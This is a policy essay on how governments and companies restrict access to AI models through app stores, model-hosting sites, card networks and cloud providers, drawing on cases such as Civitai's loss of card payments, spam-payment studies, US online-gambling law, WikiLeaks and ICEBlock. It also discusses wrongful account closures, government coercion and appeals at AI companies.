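The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* explains why the legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin was wrong to accuse DeepSeek of illegally transferring data to China. European regulators' own guidelines don't count it as a "transfer" when a foreign company collects data directly from users, although other data protection rules may still apply. Christakis also objects to making Apple and Google judge such questions. When a company has no base in the EU and refuses to cooperate, he would have the authorities use a binding order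 under Article 9 of the same Act, which the recipient can challenge. That divides the work better, because the authority has to defend its legal theory and the store only has to carry out the order.

### Registration checks in China

China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers most AI-generated content, require app stores to check that an app has completed its security assessment and registered with the authorities. Stores must refuse or remove apps that haven't. Shortly before separate rules on generative AI took effect that August, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check how the apps label it.

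The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. That spring it began a campaign against unregistered and abusive AI products, and in June it reported dealing with more than 3,500 of them.

A store's reviewer only has to check an app against a public list, which takes about as much effort as collecting the encryption declarations Apple already asks developers for. But an app might use a registered model during the review and a different one afterwards, and the store couldn't tell, because the model runs elsewhere.

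The check also depends on conditions that few other governments have or would want. China blocks many foreign AI websites, Google's store doesn't operate there, and Apple has removed hundreds of VPN apps from its Chinese store. Without those barriers, many users would open an AI service's website instead of using its app. Registration also includes testing whether a model's answers respect political limits, so the stores enforce censorship as well as safety rules.

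### Grok and the nudification apps

In January 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok from their app stores because people had been using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The senators pointed out that both stores forbid such content, and that under government pressure both had quickly removed apps such as ICEBlock, which tracked immigration agents.

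X and Grok stayed in the app stores. X first limited image generation to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, though reporters could still get some such images from the separate Grok app. It is hard to credit the senators' letter with these changes, since it carried no penalty, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that same weekend, and Ofcom opened its investigation days later. Removing X would have cut new users off from a whole social network because of one feature. A store can't switch off a single feature, but it can refuse an app's next update until the developer fixes the feature.

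Apps built mainly to digitally undress people in images are an easier target for removal. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could do this, with about 705 million downloads combined. That total overstates the abuse because some of the apps were general image editors. Apple removed more than two dozen after the group reported them.

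Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. Also on 2 December, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop them. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. A store with weak safeguards could therefore be in breach even if nobody had reported a particular app.

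Websites are harder to reach. On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned the research. One day is too short to judge the ban, but regulators can compare later traffic with the October figure.

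### Age checks as a test of identity duties

In March 2025, Utah passed the first US age-verification law for app stores, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. These laws require stores to verify every account holder's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and share the age group with the app's developer. California's law, due to take effect in January 2027, is less demanding. The person setting up a device enters the user's age, without proof, and the operating system passes the age group to apps.

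In December 2025, a week before a Texas law requiring age checks for all apps was due to take effect, a federal judge preliminarily blocked it. He compared it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. The check tied to one kind of harmful material was easier to defend than the check on all apps. Similarly, a law requiring people to identify themselves only to use a dangerous AI capability would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it for any chatbot.

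A store has to check adults' ages too in order to identify minors. If the checks wrongly classed 1% of 250 million American adults as minors, 2.5 million people would have to appeal or ask a parent for permission. But one check by the store could replace dozens by separate apps, and an AI company that received only an age group would not need to see users' passports.

Stores can't easily extend this system to nationality, since they know an account's country but not its owner's citizenship. The checks also miss anyone who uses a website or a borrowed phone. A December 2024 draft of the federal *App Store Accountability Act* (2024) would have covered only stores with more than five million American users, leaving out smaller stores that excluded users might turn to.

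### Rules on model-hosting sites

Hosting sites write most of their own rules. Hugging Face forbids illegal material and sexual content made without consent, and relies heavily on users' reports to find violations. It can disable downloads of a model without deleting the model, and developers can require people to share contact details before getting access.

GitHub, which mainly hosts code, came to allow dangerous material that has a legitimate use. In 2021 it removed a researcher's working code for attacking email servers made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. After security researchers protested, it changed its rules to permit such code for research and to intervene when someone uses GitHub itself to deliver a live attack. In 2024 it banned projects that encourage making fake sexual images of real people.

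Civitai, a site that hosts image-generating models, long allowed models of real people if the pictures weren't sexual. It banned models of real people in May 2025, the month it lost the ability to take card payments.

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied incidents at all three sites in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. They consider AI models one of the hardest moderation problems so far, because a model can both contain illegal content and serve as an open-ended tool. Besides licences, they found sites using access restrictions, automated moderation and public discussion of their policies. They judged these practices important but limited.

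Hosting sites can automatically scan a model's files for malware, but they have to run and test the model to find out what it can do. Hugging Face holds more than two million models, so testing each for an hour on one chip would cost about $5 million at $2.50 an hour, and large models need many chips. Even if a model passed, a user could later train it in the forbidden skill on their own computer.

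In 2025, the Oxford researchers Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people. Most were on Civitai, and together the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. In 96% of cases the person was a woman. After Civitai banned such models, the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

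### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone who downloads a model file can upload it somewhere else. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted it on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, but copies kept circulating.

If each downloader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting a new copy, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% after 100 downloads, 63% after 1,000 and practically 100% after 10,000. The Oxford figures average about 430 downloads per model, which gives a 35% chance. A host therefore has a good chance of nearly ending a model's spread if it deletes a model of one private individual on the first day, but not if it deletes a famous model after a year.

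Deleting a model after others have copied it can still inconvenience lawful users. In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Users soon uploaded copies to the same site, but programs that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to another copy.

### When a store or host is the right place

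Removing apps from stores suits restrictions on casual use by the general public. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may give up if the store has no app for it, and more people give up at each further step, such as finding a website or paying on it. Removal works for this purpose only if the authorities also act against the websites. It can also be used to press a developer for changes, as in South Korea, when the developer wants the market and knows what it has to change.

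In October 2026, the US government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, including apps built on its AI, according to Mehrotra's *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (2026). App stores couldn't have helped enforce this, because they remove an app for everyone and couldn't have identified those other apps. Agencies can enforce it themselves because they control their own phones and computers and can require suppliers to state in their contracts which models they use.

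Hosting sites can restrict access to a model most effectively before anyone has downloaded it, but deleting a model quickly is also worthwhile if its only purpose is illegal. Ordering Hugging Face to delete DeepSeek's main models now would be symbolic, because millions of people have downloaded them and Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope would still offer them. The deletion would delay hackers by only a few minutes, and American researchers who study the models for flaws would lose their usual source.

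## Cutting off payment

An app store has no control over a website, but a website that sells something has to collect money, usually by card. Most card payments in Western countries pass through Visa or Mastercard. A government, brand owner or campaign group that can't act against a seller directly may therefore try to act through the seller's bank.

### How a card payment reaches the seller

When a customer pays by card for credit on an image-generating site, the site (the "merchant") sends the card details to a processor, a company that handles the technical side. The processor passes them to the merchant's bank, which uses the card network to ask the customer's bank for approval. The answer comes back by the same route, and the money moves between the two banks about a day later.

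The customer's bank sees the amount, the merchant's bank and country, and a four-digit code for the type of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy. It usually doesn't see what the customer bought.

Visa's contracts are with banks, not with the image site, and they forbid the banks' merchants to sell anything illegal in the customer's country. Each bank writes the same condition into its contracts with merchants. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that when a card network receives a complaint, it warns the merchant's bank and mentions possible fines. The bank investigates and may contest the complaint. If it doesn't, it has to stop the sales or pay fines that rise each time, and the network can eventually expel the bank.

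The bank also has financial leverage over the merchant. If a merchant disappears, its bank must cover refunds to customers, so banks charge risky merchants more (sometimes 10% of sales, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop) and commonly hold back a tenth of their revenue for three to six months. A merchant that the bank expels for illegal trading can lose all the money held back.

### Three banks behind most spam

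The best evidence that payment is a bottleneck comes from a study of junk email. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected almost 970 million web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites and picked out shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Forty-five sales organisations ran these shops and paid spammers a commission.

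The researchers then tried to buy something from each main organisation, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. Of 120 attempts, 76 went through, and the card issuer identified the banks that had handled the payments. There were only 13, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam.

That figure is a share of emails, not of sales. It is also based on the assumption that all of an organisation's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases nearly always confirmed.

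Sellers could cheaply replace everything except their merchant accounts. A web address cost under $1 in bulk, and a server whose owner ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank had not appeared in the earlier orders.

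Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American customers' banks should refuse certain types of payment to the banks on such a list, though they expected significant political obstacles. Test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

### What happened when banks closed accounts

Brand owners soon began complaining to the card networks about individual merchants instead. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 organisations selling medicines or pirated software for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the merchant account stopped appearing within 30 days of a complaint.

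The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same organisation.

| Account that disappeared | Next payment went to the same bank | Next payment went to another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 accounts without a complaint | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| 48 accounts with a complaint | 10% | 69% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to other banks. Software sellers fared worse after complaints, with no purchase succeeding after 6 of the 16 closures that followed one, compared with 8 of the 44 other closures. Complaints made no such difference for sellers of medicines, where no purchase succeeded after 4 of the 32 closures that followed a complaint and 26 of the 141 others. These numbers are small, but they fit what the sellers were writing.

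In November 2011 a large software company, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, began complaining about every organisation that sold its programs and each new account they opened. Within weeks, one seller had told its advertisers that it was closing until it found a new bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all such organisations had closed. The complaints probably don't explain all of this, since a Latvian bank that several sellers used collapsed the same month for unrelated reasons.

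Two of the software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generic versions. They also disguised their payments, and the share with a false business code, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% by mid-2012. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away buyers. One advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders were going through. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), dishonest processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

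A simple calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose a seller makes $20,000 profit a month on sales of $100,000, and its bank holds back $10,000 a month, which the seller loses when the account closes. If opening a new account costs *K* in fees and lost trade, an account that lasts *n* months is worth

(20,000 − 10,000)*n* − *K*.

With *K* at $25,000, each account must last two and a half months for the seller to break even. If complaints close every account after one month, the seller loses $15,000 per account. If accounts last six months, the seller makes $35,000 on each. These figures are invented, but McCoy and colleagues also concluded from their data that occasional closures raise sellers' costs and only persistent closures make them quit.

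Neither study measured how many people stopped using pirated software. People who could no longer buy a copy by card could often download one for free.

### The US law against online gambling

Congress had already written payment blocking into law with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for illegal online bets, but it did not make placing a bet a crime. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to make payment companies identify and block such payments.

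Much of the Act's effect came before any bank had to block a payment. PartyPoker, one of the largest poker sites, and FirePay, a payment processor, stopped serving Americans on 13 October 2006, the day President Bush signed the Act. This surprised Rose (2006), a professor of gambling law, who thought the Act should have added little to what operators already had to fear. He noted that every gambling company with publicly traded shares was "running for cover". Unlike some privately owned rivals, those companies had to answer to investors and stock exchanges.

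The duty on banks was harder to carry out. The Act covered only "unlawful" gambling, and Gambling and the Law's *Prohibition 2.0* notes that it was often difficult to find a law that clearly made a particular online bet illegal. According to Rose (2008), the first draft of the regulations was a potential nightmare for banks because they would have had to examine individual transactions. The final version mainly required written procedures and let card companies rely on business codes. Electronic Payments International gave the starting date as 1 December 2009, but regulators later delayed it by six months.

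Gambling payments carry their own merchant code, so a bank could refuse them all. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 protected banks that blocked a payment they reasonably believed was illegal, and gave them little reason to let doubtful payments through. After New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many banks kept declining lawful deposits.

Several large poker sites stayed in the American market. In April 2011, federal prosecutors charged the founders of three of them, including PokerStars, alleging that they had disguised deposits as payments to sham online shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls. If the charges were right, the sites had got round the blocks for more than four years, much as the pharmacies did.

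There seems to be no careful estimate of how much the Act reduced online gambling by Americans. The record suggests that it drove out the companies with the most to lose and that reaching the rest took criminal prosecution. Gambling and the Law's *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act* had predicted that the bank regulations would have almost no effect on the average player.

### Civitai

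Civitai, the image-model site that lost its card payments in May 2025, sells memberships and a virtual currency called Buzz, which users spend to make images. According to Civitai (2025), payment companies told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose card payments.

Civitai first tried to keep card payments by making smaller concessions. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes didn't satisfy the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave three days' notice that card payments would end, but the processor left a day early. That same week, Civitai banned models of real people, which it described as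 a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment firms.

The site stayed open. Before the cut-off, it urged customers to buy a year's membership or a large stock of Buzz. Afterwards it took gift cards and cryptocurrency, and it planned to take direct bank transfers. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some of that fall must be due to the new bans, and some to customers having stocked up in May.

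In October, Civitai turned a second site, Civitai Green, into a separate business that takes cards and allows no sexual content. The main site kept its sexual content and went on without cards. The payment companies had split the business in two, although much of what they objected to was legal. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), written after a dispute over adult video games, says its network allows all lawful purchases, but a processor can still turn away a lawful business it considers too risky.

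Many of the models moved to other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 23,947 image models from eight sites, all advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules restrict. Most were sexual, and over a third copied protected characters or brands, so many of them are legal. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, almost half of all the models recorded as new across the eight sites that month appeared on CivArchive, an archive with no published content rules. About 12% of the models in the study were still available there after the original site had banned them.

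Civitai itself didn't empty out either. It gained 451 models of these kinds in April and 446 in May.

Models of real people fared somewhat worse. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, and 5,000, about a tenth, had reappeared on Hugging Face. This count is a minimum, because the copies had names such as "Test model" and people could find them only through an outside index. 404 Media (2025) reported that other creators went to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which then restricted the same material in July after similar pressure. The pressure worked on each business that needed card payments but not on volunteers who copied files for free.

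There were fairly few of these volunteers, though. Wang and colleagues traced CivArchive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could find and remove the files far more easily than any payment company could.

### Who a payment cut-off can reach

Payment companies are best placed to act against businesses that sell the general public something clearly illegal. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to drop sellers of tools for making fake sexual images, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Some of these sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their sites. An investigator can make a test purchase, trace the seller's bank and complain, as the software company did in 2011. Most buyers won't go to much trouble to pay another way.

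The same method works less well against people who resell access to a restricted hosted model. The developer could make the test purchases, as the brand owner does, but the network rule that Krebs on Security describes depends on the law where the customer lives. A dealer in Shanghai who sells Claude accounts to Chinese customers may break Anthropic's terms and American export law without breaking any Chinese law, and he can take payment through Chinese apps that Visa doesn't run. A bank also couldn't identify such sales by their code, because AI access apparently has no code of its own and looks like any other software purchase.

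| Person using the model | What a payment company can stop | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a site selling fake nudes | The site's merchant account | Large, if complaints continue |
| Customer of a dealer in a restricted model | The dealer's account, if it uses the main networks | Moderate at best |
| Someone who downloads open weights | Nothing, except the hosting site's income | Very small |
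| Thief using a company's account | Nothing, since the company's own payments look normal | None |
| Group working for a foreign government | Payments in names it has already used | Small |

A government that wants to use a model can easily afford a subscription and can pay through a front company or a citizen of another country. The largest users are a little more exposed to payment restrictions, because renting thousands of chips means moving millions of dollars through banks. But the banks learn only that one company paid another for computing.

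Payment companies are also poor at applying rules about particular users. A customer's bank can refuse one card, but it doesn't know which model the customer wants. A merchant's bank can only cut off all of the merchant's customers at once. Neither could have carried out the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

### Prepaid credit, cryptocurrency and the cloud's bill

Prepayment delays the effect of cutting off payment. A Civitai customer who bought an annual membership on 21 May 2025 had paid for access until the following May, which no bank could revoke. Only the seller can cancel a prepaid balance, because the seller keeps the record of it. An order to a payment company would therefore need a matching order to the seller to take effect quickly. Gift cards also weaken enforcement, because the bank sees a purchase from a shop but not who later spends the card.

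Cryptocurrency bypasses the merchant's bank. Sellers of pirated software tried Bitcoin after 2011, but McCoy and colleagues reported that it had not worked for them. Civitai had more mixed results, keeping almost half its buyers with cryptocurrency among the alternatives. Cryptocurrency is easier to buy now than it was in the early 2010s, though most casual customers still won't bother. Someone who plans to break into computers for money will probably own some already. A seller with large takings may still have trouble spending the money, because exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars check their customers and screen them against sanctions lists, and the companies behind dollar-linked coins such as Tether can freeze those coins.

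Payment companies usually can't tell when a business is buying access to an AI model. A hospital that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock gets one AWS bill for storage, computing and models, and may settle it by bank transfer. If it pays by card, the card network processes only a single payment to AWS. Similarly, customers of a reseller such as OpenRouter pay into one balance that they can spend on many developers' models, and payment for a subscription bought inside an iPhone app usually goes to Apple first.

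When a customer pays for a model through AWS or Apple, Visa could stop payment for that model only by blocking all payments to that company, which no government is likely to ask it to do. AWS and Apple are better placed to restrict access because they can refuse the customer's request before charging for it.

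## Handling wrongful refusals, appeals and government pressure

Any company that enforces a restriction will sometimes refuse someone it should have served. A check may match the wrong person, or a rule may block thousands of harmless people along with a few dangerous ones. An official may pressure the company to drop a customer who has broken no law, or the company may obey one government at the expense of customers who live under another. An appeals process can correct a mistaken match but can do little about the other cases.

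### Wrong matches and overbroad rules

In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost access to private projects and paid services but could still use public code. GitHub applied the restrictions by location and offered a form to people it had wrongly placed in one of those territories. The form could help an engineer in Berlin who had once logged in from Tehran on a family visit, but not a student living in Tehran, because GitHub had located her correctly and the form could not change the rule.

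GitHub needed the US government's permission to lift its block on users in Iran. About 18 months after the block, it obtained a licence covering all its services there, free and paid, according to GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021). MSPoweruser reported that GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had spent two years persuading the Treasury, and that it was still seeking licences for Crimea and Syria. In the meantime, restrictions arising from US sanctions left Iranians relying on domestic services that the state could monitor and censor, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021).

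Banks do something similar when they close the accounts of a whole class of customers without examining each one. The US Treasury calls this "de-risking", and its April 2023 study found that the "primary factor" was profitability, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues 'De-Risking Strategy'*, which lists the cost of checks, worries about reputation and unclear regulatory expectations among the influences. Vixio reports that, for firms that send money to high-risk countries, the Treasury found the cost of checking and monitoring an account often exceeded what the bank earned from it. The earlier calculation predicted overcompliance under these conditions.

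Thomson Reuters lists the bank customers with the worst problems as money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks that send few payments. Nearly all banks came to refuse Somali-American money-transfer firms, according to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*. The Treasury found that account closures drive money out of the regulated system, so officials see less of it.

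The law firm Davis Polk complained that the Treasury had played down the government's own part in account closures. The complaint seems fair, since regulators strongly influence how much the checks cost. The Treasury did recommend looking for ways to give charities and money-transfer firms longer notice before a closure. Some countries go further: France gives residents a right to an account and quick appeals against closures, and Belgium extends the right to businesses, according to *UK payment accounts access and closures*, a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

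### Pressure on companies to drop lawful customers

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing secret US diplomatic cables. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman asked Amazon about hosting the site, and on 1 December Amazon removed it from AWS. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken AWS's terms by publishing material it didn't own. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations within about a week. No court had ruled against WikiLeaks, and in January 2011 the Treasury declined a congressman's request to put it on the sanctions list. WikiLeaks later said the cut-off had cost it 95% of its revenue. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order that Valitor, Visa's local partner, reopen the account that had collected the donations.

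The US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to find banks and processors that served fraudulent merchants. In 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had earlier published a list of merchant types associated with high risk that included gun and ammunition sellers as well as Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation but had given some bankers the impression that it wanted them to drop payday lenders.

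Any regulator that publishes warning signs to make a "reason to know" standard workable faces this danger. The signs should describe conduct, such as a high rate of reversed payments, and leave out lawful trades. Rules that US bank regulators issued in 2026 address part of the problem. They bar three regulators from pushing banks to drop customers over their beliefs, or solely over lawful but politically disfavoured business, according to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, published with those three and a fourth bank regulator. Customers of cloud companies have no equivalent protection.

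Private campaigners can apply pressure too. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group, urged card networks and payment companies to stop serving sites that sold games depicting rape and incest. The game store Steam removed hundreds of titles. Its rival itch.io hid thousands of adult works from search, including many that nobody had complained about, and restored the free ones a week later. Mastercard denied requiring any removals, but Steam's owner, Valve, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule on harm to its brand. Because each company pointed to another, a developer who lost a listing had nobody to appeal to.

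The government was directly involved in Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had contacted Apple, "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so, according to the developer's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Officials said the app endangered agents, and the FBI had said that a gunman who attacked an immigration office in Dallas the month before had looked for such apps. The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued. The government replied that Apple had its own reasons for moderating its store, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, which lists no ruling as of mid-November 2026.

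In a similar case that has gone further, the maker of Eyes Up, another app Apple removed, sued the government alongside the organiser of a Facebook group that tracked agents around Chicago and had about 70,000 members. A federal judge found that the government's demands had probably violated the First Amendment, and the government settled in November, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026).

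### What US courts count as coercion

The First Amendment restrains the government but leaves companies free to choose what they carry, so when an official pressures a company to drop something, a court has to decide whether the government was responsible for the company's decision. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, and police officers had visited to ask what they had done about them. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but a distributor reasonably understood its notices as threats, and the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

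A federal appeals court applied the same principle to payments in 2015. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting their cards be used to pay for ads on Backpage, a classified-ads site with an adult section. According to WILMap, Stanford University's database of internet law, the networks stopped payments for every kind of ad on the site. Dart's letter also cited the money-laundering statute, and his office boasted afterwards of having compelled the networks, according to Reason's *Backpage.com Wins First Amendment Victory Against Censorious Sheriff*. The court ruled that Dart could criticise Backpage but couldn't threaten the companies it depended on. His suspicions weren't baseless, since federal authorities seized the site in 2018 and the company pleaded guilty to a trafficking charge,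 but by writing to the card networks he had avoided having to prove them.

The Supreme Court set out the current test in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). A claimant must show that, in context, a company could reasonably have understood an official to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's power over the company, what the official said and how the company reacted. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated infractions by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. Such an offer of leniency can count as a threat. The fact that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal did not defeat its claim. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from damages.

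Plaintiffs in such a case must also show that the government's pressure caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and several individuals said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to delete posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Court ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, because the platforms had their own reasons to enforce their own policies and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials caused the removals.

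That litigation ended in March 2026 with a *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. The decree bars three federal agencies for ten years from threatening five platforms with punishment over the plaintiffs' lawful posts. Officials may still give platforms information and say that posts are wrong. If officials break the terms, the judge can only order them to withdraw what they said. The settlement does not limit the government's authority to investigate and prosecute crimes and threats to national security, and officials would probably invoke national security in most disputes over AI models.

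### An official telephones a cloud company

The cases suggest how a US court would probably view different versions of a phone call from a Commerce Department official to a cloud company about a model the company sells.

| What the official says | Probable view |
|---|---|
| Testers have got round the model's safeguards, and here is their report | Information, which the company may use as it likes |
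| The model is dangerous, and a responsible company would drop it | Persuasion, though it carries more weight from someone who rules on the company's export licences |
| Your chip licences may take longer while you sell it | A threat, and unlawful if the aim is to suppress speech |
| We could close an unrelated inquiry if you dropped it | An inducement, which the Court treated like a threat in *Vullo* |
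| A formal order will reach you tonight | Lawful if a statute supports the order, which the company can then challenge |

The official's aim matters as much as the wording of the demand. A demand to drop a model because of its political answers would closely resemble what the NRA alleged against Vullo. If the objection is that the model writes working exploits, the developer would first have to persuade a judge that those answers are protected speech. Legion's lawsuit raised a related argument, but the company dropped the case before any ruling. The developer could also argue that the official had exceeded the powers Congress granted. That argument is harder to make if the demand came by telephone instead of by letter, because a call leaves no written decision for a court to examine.

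*Murthy* adds another obstacle, because the cloud company can nearly always point to something in its own terms that justified the removal. In the Backpage and ICEBlock cases, the plaintiffs' best evidence came from officials who publicly announced their success. An official who applied pressure privately would leave no such evidence. The company should therefore record who called, from which agency, what they asked for and whether any law required it. It should also ask for the request in writing and tell the developer unless the law forbids it. A company that wants the official's goodwill has little reason to do this voluntarily, so developers should require it in their contracts.

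### Whether companies may refuse whom they like

Cloud companies and AI developers can answer most complaints by saying that nobody is entitled to their services. They reserve the right to suspend customers, and a customer who loses one supplier can often find another. Private companies also have free-speech rights, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Requiring a company to prove its suspicions before closing an account could also give a hacker time to finish an attack.

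This argument is strongest when customers have real alternatives, and it weakens when every supplier refuses the same people. Each bank that turned away a Somali-American money-transfer firm may have had a defensible reason, but together the banks nearly shut those firms out of banking. An official whose threat led to the refusal also cannot use this argument as a defence. US law limits some private refusals too. An 1866 civil rights law forbids racial discrimination in contracts, and several courts have applied it to discrimination against non-citizens. An American cloud company that turned away all foreigners without a legal order might therefore be sued.

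It would make sense for customers' rights to depend on the type of model. Nobody needs a right to access Mythos 5, and a developer should be able to refuse an applicant it doubts. An ordinary model that a business already relies on is more like a bank account, and a customer who loses access should get at least a reason and an appeal.

### Foreign customers and another country's orders

A company can harm a foreign customer by correctly applying a rule that has nothing to do with the customer's own law. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had been in touch with the court throughout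 the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The AP report and Microsoft's statement can both be true, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its contract. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off staff email and Teams accounts at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions. The EU had put Nayara on its sanctions list a few days earlier, on 18 July, but neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted unilaterally and blocked it from its own data and from software it had already paid for. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping it running.

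An appeal would not have helped Nayara or Khan much, since both were on the sanctions lists. Nayara got its service back after going to court in its own country, where Microsoft has a large business to protect. Khan had no similar leverage against US sanctions, and foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 were in much the same position as him.

Suppliers can promise to resist government pressure, as Microsoft did in April 2025 when it said it would contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. But that promise hardly covers sanctions on one official. Buyers can protect themselves better by negotiating a notice period and the right to retrieve their data, and by testing a second supplier's model in advance. A hospital or ministry that can't tolerate any interruption could keep an open-weight model on its own machines, even if that model is weaker.

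### Appeals at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let people appeal after losing an account, and each company reviews its own decisions. Anthropic publishes the most useful figures. In the second half of 2025 it banned about 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, so roughly one appeal in 30 succeeded.

Most of the accounts Anthropic banned probably belonged to spammers and fraudsters who opened new ones, which would explain why fewer than 4% appealed. But if even 1% of the bans were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 14,500 accounts and restored fewer than one in eight of them on appeal. The low success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic rarely errs, or that its reviewers tend to confirm the original decision.

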